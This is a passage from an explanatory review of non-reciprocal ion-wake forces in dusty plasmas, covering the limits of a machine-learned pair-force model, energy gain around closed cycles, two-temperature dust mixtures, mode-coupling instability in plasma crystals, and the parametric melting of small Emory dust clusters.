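With its inputs, the pair network can account for most of the effects above, including a weaker non-linear wake, the charge in the electrode, ion shadows and the effect of collisions on the wake. It could also learn how charge loss changes the force between two particles.

The network returns only the total force between two particles, so its output can't show which plasma effect is responsible. If a learned force faded unusually fast with distance, for example, the cause could be the wake or the electrode. Telling them apart would require experiments that changed one condition at a time, such as the height of the dust above the electrode.

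The network's assumptions also prevent it from representing a tilted wake that makes the forces on two identical particles at the same height unequal, or a charge that depends on whether a particle is approaching or leaving. Nor can it properly describe how charge loss changes the confining force, because that change depends on where the pair is in the chamber.

Forces that depend on a third particle are a more basic problem. Suppose particle C moves directly above particle A and reduces A's charge. The force between A and another particle, B, then weakens, even though neither A nor B has moved. The pair network would still return the same force.

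*Nonreciprocal many-body physics* describes a 2025 experiment that found forces of this general kind in air. Three polystyrene particles levitated by sound exerted non-reciprocal forces that could not be split into forces between pairs.

In March 2023, Yu, Burton and colleagues reported in a conference abstract, *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, that their model failed in "certain regimes" where forces between many particles dominated. The abstract does not identify those regimes. In the later paper by Yu and colleagues, the model's R² was above 0.99 in all five experiments, so many-particle forces probably did not dominate there.

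Many-particle forces could still have been present. The typical error in the 15-particle experiment was 9%, or about 40 millimetres per second squared for a particle accelerating at 450. A many-particle force could be as strong as the non-reciprocal part of the force in the worked example and still fit within that error.

One could look for such forces in the published tracks by checking whether the model's errors are larger when a third particle is directly above one member of a close pair. If they are, charge loss or merging wakes would be a likely cause.

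## How one-sided forces feed energy into the dust

Unequal forces can change both where the dust goes and how much energy it has. If two particles move and then return to where they started, the forces between them can leave them with more energy than before. This extra energy can melt a dust crystal, or a cluster of only two particles.

### Net work over a closed cycle

In *Complex plasmas*, Kompaneets (2007) treats the non-reciprocal part of the force as an extra "external" force on each particle. Its strength depends on the two particles' relative positions, so it can be strong in one part of a cycle and weak in another.

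Take the pair from the earlier worked example, in which one particle is 0.15 millimetres higher and the extra push on both is toward the upper one's side. Suppose they stay at the same heights and go through four steps:

1. The particles move together, from 0.6 to 0.3 millimetres apart horizontally, while their midpoint stays still.
2. The pair moves 0.1 millimetres in the direction of the extra push.
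3. The particles separate to 0.6 millimetres again, with their midpoint still.
4. The pair moves 0.1 millimetres back to where it started.

In step 3, the reciprocal part of the force returns exactly the energy it absorbed in step 1. The non-reciprocal part does no net work in either step, because the particles move equal distances in opposite directions. The energy gain comes from steps 2 and 4, because the forces on the pair add up to 2.49 units in step 2, where they help the motion, but only 0.22 units in step 4, where they oppose it.

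For particles with 10,000 electron charges, the cycle adds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 33 electronvolts. That is more than a thousand times the average energy of a particle's random horizontal motion at room temperature.

The same steps in reverse order would remove 33 electronvolts. As *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* points out, the work done around a loop can have either sign. Dust gains energy only if it tends to move in the direction of the extra push when that push is strong.

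The energy comes from the ion flow. An argon ion moving at 2 kilometres per second carries about 0.8 electronvolts, so the cycle uses the energy of 40 ions. Roughly a billion ions pass within 0.1 millimetres of an Emory particle every second.

This exchange is a general feature of non-reciprocal forces. Loos and Klapp (2020) showed in *Irreversibility, heat and information flows induced by non-reciprocal interactions* that, under fairly general conditions, non-reciprocal coupling alone is enough to cause a steady flow of energy through a system. Such a system cannot be in equilibrium.

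In a sheath, the dust can also gain energy because its charge or the screening changes with height. Kompaneets warns against treating these effects separately from the non-reciprocal forces, since some instabilities need more than one of them.

### Two kinds of dust at two temperatures

Ivlev and colleagues studied a large mixture of two kinds of particle, A and B. In their model, particles of the same kind exert equal forces on each other, but an A particle feels a stronger force from a B particle than the B particle feels from it. Δ is again the ratio of the non-reciprocal part of the force to the reciprocal part.

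If Δ is the same at every distance, the change of masses described earlier makes the forces equal again. The repulsion between particles of the same kind has to be rescaled as well. Ordinary equilibrium statistics then applies to the rescaled particles, and one of its basic results is that both kinds have the same average kinetic energy. But the calculation divided the mass of A by 1 + Δ and the mass of B by 1 − Δ. Putting the real masses back gives

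T_A/T_B = (1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)

T_A and T_B are kinetic temperatures, which measure the average energy of each kind's random motion. If Δ is ½, A is three times as hot as B. In an ordinary mixture, collisions would even out the temperatures, but here they maintain the difference. This balance is possible only if Δ is less than 1.

For ion wakes, Δ varies with distance. The theory predicts that both temperatures then keep rising if there is no gas drag, eventually in proportion to t^(2/3), where t is time. The rise slows because faster particles spend less time near each other and deflect each other less. The ratio of the temperatures still settles at a fixed value.

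Ivlev and colleagues checked this with a simulation of 40,000 soft spheres, for which the theory predicted a final temperature ratio of 3.1. The simulated temperatures approached the predicted curves from every starting temperature, but cold mixtures first stayed at nearly the same temperature for a long time and then heated up abruptly.

With gas drag, the temperatures stop rising but their ratio hardly changes. Drag can also hold a cold mixture in its quiet state indefinitely.

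### The test with two layers

*Statistical mechanics for non-reciprocal forces* (Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues, 2014), the first version of the theory, contained no experiment but suggested dusty plasma as a place to look. The 2015 paper added an experiment with two kinds of plastic sphere in argon at 0.68 pascals. The upper spheres were 9.19 micrometres across. The lower ones were larger, at 11.36 micrometres, but made of a lighter plastic, so the two kinds floated at almost the same height, in two layers whose separation the physicists could adjust with the radio-frequency power.

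| Power (W) | Height difference (mm) | Upper layer (K) | Lower layer (K) | Temperature ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 1,250 | 1,100 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.35 |

The theory correctly predicted that the upper layer would be hotter, because the horizontal repulsion on its particles is stronger, and that the temperature ratio between the layers would increase with their height difference.

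Gas drag is a partial alternative explanation. It slows the lower particles about 25% faster than the upper ones, so a process that heated both layers equally would also leave the upper layer hotter. That could account for the ratio at 20 watts but probably not the ratio at 10 watts, since the drag did not change with the power.

The size of the effect is less certain. The constant-Δ formula gives Δ values of about 0.06 and 0.15 for the two ratios. In theory, Δ is proportional to the height difference when that difference is small, but here Δ more than doubled while the height difference rose by only 36%. The lower power probably also changed the wakes and the screening.

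### Vibrations that grow in a crystal

Random collisions heat the dust gradually, but regular vibrations can gain energy much faster if they have the right timing. Couëdel, Nosenko and colleagues saw this in single layers of 1,000 to 15,000 particles (*Direct observation of mode-coupling instability in two-dimensional plasma crystals*, 2010).

In one experiment, researchers lowered the gas pressure in small steps. At 0.90 pascals, the particles in the middle of the crystal, where they were most crowded, began to vibrate both horizontally and vertically. Their energy grew exponentially until that part of the crystal melted. The crystal always re-formed when the researchers raised the pressure or power again.

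The vibrations travel through the crystal as waves, and the ion wakes link the vertical waves to the horizontal ones. If one particle rises above its neighbour, the non-reciprocal part of the force between them pushes both sideways. If two particles at the same height move closer together, the wakes pull both down harder.

Couëdel, Zhdanov and colleagues (2011), in *Wave mode coupling due to plasma wakes in two-dimensional plasma crystals*, explain the growth with a simple chain of particles. A wave in the chain has a frequency Ω that satisfies

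(Ω² − Ω_h²)(Ω² − Ω_v²) = −σ²

Ω_h and Ω_v are the frequencies the horizontal and vertical waves would have without the link. The strength of the link, σ, is proportional to the wake's charge and to its distance below the particle. Suppose the two frequencies meet at the same value, Ω₀. The equation becomes

(Ω² − Ω₀²)² = −σ²

No real number has a negative square, so Ω must be complex. One combination of the two waves therefore dies away while another grows exponentially, at a rate of about σ/2Ω₀. If the right-hand side were positive, the waves would have two slightly different real frequencies and would not grow. With reciprocal forces, the frequencies of a stable crystal are always real.

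Gas drag reduces the growth rate by γ/2, where γ is the drag coefficient. The crystal can therefore melt this way only if γ is less than σ/Ω₀. The vertical confinement must also be weak enough, or the particles close enough together, for the two frequencies to meet.

To confirm the cause, Couëdel and colleagues measured the horizontal and vertical waves at the same time. At 7 watts, their frequencies were well separated and the crystal was stable. At 5 watts, the frequencies met at about 11 hertz, and the vibrations were strongest at that point, as the theory predicted.

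Two-layer crystals may melt differently from single-layer ones. In *Investigating Solid-Fluid Phase Coexistence in DC Plasma Bilayer Crystals*, Mangamuri, Couëdel and Jaiswal (2025) lowered the voltage on a ring around a two-layer crystal from 140 to 103 volts. The gap between the layers shrank, more particles formed vertical pairs, and the middle melted while the edge stayed solid. The melting coincided with stronger non-reciprocal forces, but the vertical waves lacked the hot spots that single-layer theory predicts. Changing the ring voltage also alters the sheath, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of these forces.

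### Emory clusters that melt and re-form

Shu and colleagues studied much smaller groups, of 2, 3, 7 and 18 particles. The particles in each group were nearly identical, whereas Yu and colleagues mixed three sizes in the force study. Most of the time, each group formed an orderly cluster that rotated as a whole. Every few tens of seconds, the cluster melted. The particles suddenly sped up and swapped places, then slowed down and formed a cluster again. Nothing outside the plasma triggered these bursts.

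The physicists tracked the dust in three dimensions and used a statistical method to separate its motion into simple patterns. Three particles have six horizontal patterns and three vertical ones. Two of these patterns grew at the same time before the cluster melted. In one, the whole cluster bobbed up and down 14.57 times a second. In the other, called breathing, the triangle expanded and shrank 7.42 times a second.

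The bobbing is almost exactly twice as fast as the breathing. This pattern appeared in every experiment where a cluster melted and was absent when the cluster stayed quiet.

A frequency ratio of two is typical of parametric coupling, in which one motion repeatedly changes the stiffness of another. For example, shaking a tray of liquid up and down can create surface waves at half the shaking frequency. In the plasma, a particle's charge increases as it sinks, so the bobbing alternately strengthens and weakens the repulsion between the particles. If this happens twice per breathing cycle, it can increase the amplitude of the breathing.

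The crystal instability requires the horizontal and vertical frequencies to be nearly equal. Kompaneets found a similar theoretical requirement for clusters of two or three particles. The Emory clusters therefore melt by a different mechanism, though one that also depends on a link between vertical and horizontal motion.

### How bobbing and breathing amplify each other

Parametric coupling doesn't need non-reciprocal forces, but on its own it usually limits itself. As the breathing grows, its frequency shifts and no longer matches the bobbing, so the growth stops. In the experiments, however, both motions kept growing until the cluster melted.

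Shu and colleagues attribute this to the downward pull that particles at the same height exert on each other through their wakes. This pull strengthens as the cluster shrinks and weakens as it expands, so the breathing pushes the whole cluster down in a regular rhythm. The bobbing and the breathing strengthen each other.

The pull repeats once per breathing cycle, at half the frequency of the bobbing, but it also has a component at twice the breathing frequency, which matches the bobbing. This component arises because the pull increases much more when the particles move closer than it decreases when they move apart. With the simulation's wake and two level particles 0.8 millimetres apart, moving them 0.2 millimetres closer increases the pull about three times as much as moving them 0.2 millimetres further apart reduces it.

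In the experiment, the component at the breathing frequency produced a second, smaller peak in the cluster's vertical motion, at about half the bobbing frequency. Reciprocal forces could not push the cluster as a whole, so Shu and colleagues take this peak as their main experimental evidence for the feedback. The evidence is indirect because the other component amplifies the bobbing, and the large peak from the bobbing itself hides that component.

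The physicists could calculate the work directly in the simulation. During each breath, the reciprocal part of the force took energy from the cluster and returned it, with only a small surplus as the breathing grew. The non-reciprocal part kept adding energy to the cluster.

### The two-oscillator model

Shu and colleagues reduced the process to two equations, one for the breathing, x₁, and one for the bobbing, x₂:

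ẍ₁ + ω₁²(1 + εx₂)x₁ + γẋ₁ = 0

ẍ₂ + ω₂²x₂ + γẋ₂ = a cos(ω₂t) + f(x₁)

One dot means a rate of change with time, and two dots mean an acceleration. The natural frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ are 2π times the number of cycles per second. ε sets how strongly the bobbing changes the stiffness of the breathing. The term with a is a steady rhythmic push that stands in for the noisy plasma, and f(x₁) is the feedback from the wakes.

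Without the feedback, the breathing grows in proportion to e^(g₀t), where

g₀ = −γ/2 + √(P² − δ²/4), with P = aεω₁/(4γω₂) and δ = ω₂ − 2ω₁

P measures how strongly the bobbing drives the breathing, and δ is the mismatch between the bobbing frequency and twice the breathing frequency. The measured frequencies give a δ of about 1.7 per second. For a 10.55-micrometre particle at 0.9 pascals, γ is about 1.0 per second. With these values, P would have to exceed about 1.0 per second for the breathing to grow.

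The feedback force is approximately f₁x₁ + f₂x₁². The first term produces the half-frequency peak, and the second drives the bobbing. Including the second term changes the growth rate to

g = g₀ + εω₁f₂|A|²/[16ω₂(2g₀ + γ/2)]

|A| is the size of the breathing motion. In ordinary parametric coupling with a steady push, the growth rate is fixed. Here it increases with the square of the motion, so the larger the breathing becomes, the faster it grows. With the values in the paper, g₀ is 0.525 per second, and breathing at that rate would take 4.4 seconds to grow tenfold. The feedback shortens this time.

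The formula agrees very closely with a numerical solution of the two equations, which confirms that the approximations in the algebra are sound. Both calculations start from the same model, so their agreement does not test the model against measurements of the dust. The model also cannot describe the melted state, because the breathing pattern no longer exists once the particles start swapping places. Gas drag then removes energy until the cluster re-forms.

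### Melting with the wake switched off

An experimenter cannot remove the wakes while keeping the dust afloat, so Shu and colleagues simulated three particles with random vertical kicks, first with a positive charge below each particle to represent its wake and then without it.

When the simulation included the wake, the breathing and bobbing grew together and the cluster melted. The simulated frequencies were 7.28 and 14.95 per second, close to the measured ones, and the half-frequency peak appeared. Without the wake, the cluster melted only with unrealistically strong kicks that made it bob further than the real one did, and the half-frequency peak disappeared.

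The physicists measured how often the cluster melted by counting reversals in the order of the three particles around the triangle. With a wake charge fraction of 0.3, the simulated rate approached the experimental rate at a noise strength of 0.15. Without a wake, the simulated rate was still well below the experimental rate at a noise strength of 0.25.

The wake also changed the pattern of the motion. The simulation with stronger noise and no wake had an average kinetic energy of 0.102 femtojoules, similar to the 0.118 femtojoules with weaker noise and a wake. But its energy varied like that of particles in a hot gas, with no distinct bursts, while the cluster with a wake alternated between long quiet periods and short violent ones, as in the experiment.

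### Why 18 particles melt differently

The cluster of 18 particles also melted, but less explosively. It has an inner and an outer ring, and when it breathes, one ring moves inward while the other moves outward. Some particles therefore get closer to their neighbours while others move away. The changes in the downward pull largely cancel, so the breathing does not push the cluster up and down as a whole.

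The half-frequency peak did not appear in the experiment or in simulations with or without a wake. In the simulations, the total downward force also did not change with the size of the breathing. Bobbing can still amplify the breathing through the changing charge, but the breathing does not amplify the bobbing.

The gas pressure was 0.5 pascals for this cluster, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for the others. Lower pressure reduces drag, which should make violent melting easier, so the pressure difference is unlikely to explain why this cluster melted more gently.

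Larger groups can melt without non-reciprocal forces. In earlier work from Burton's laboratory, crystals of hundreds of particles switched between order and disorder because a few particles were larger or smaller than the rest. Vertical bobbing made these odd particles vibrate strongly, which started the melting.

### A wake set by hand

In their simulations, Shu and colleagues chose the wake's position and charge instead of using the pair force that the Emory network learned. They also chose the noise strength. A stronger wake or stronger noise makes the cluster melt more often, so matching the melting rate does not determine the strength of either.

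The feedback depends on a vertical force, so the learned force, which is only horizontal, could not have replaced this wake. The melting clusters are therefore separate evidence for the wakes, because they suggest that particles at the same height pull each other down.

The simulations also leave out the charge a particle can lose near another particle's wake. This omission could matter most just before melting, when the particles are closest together. Shu and colleagues call the agreement with experiment qualitative. The simulation reproduces the sequence of events and the half-frequency peak but does not measure the strength of the real downward pull.
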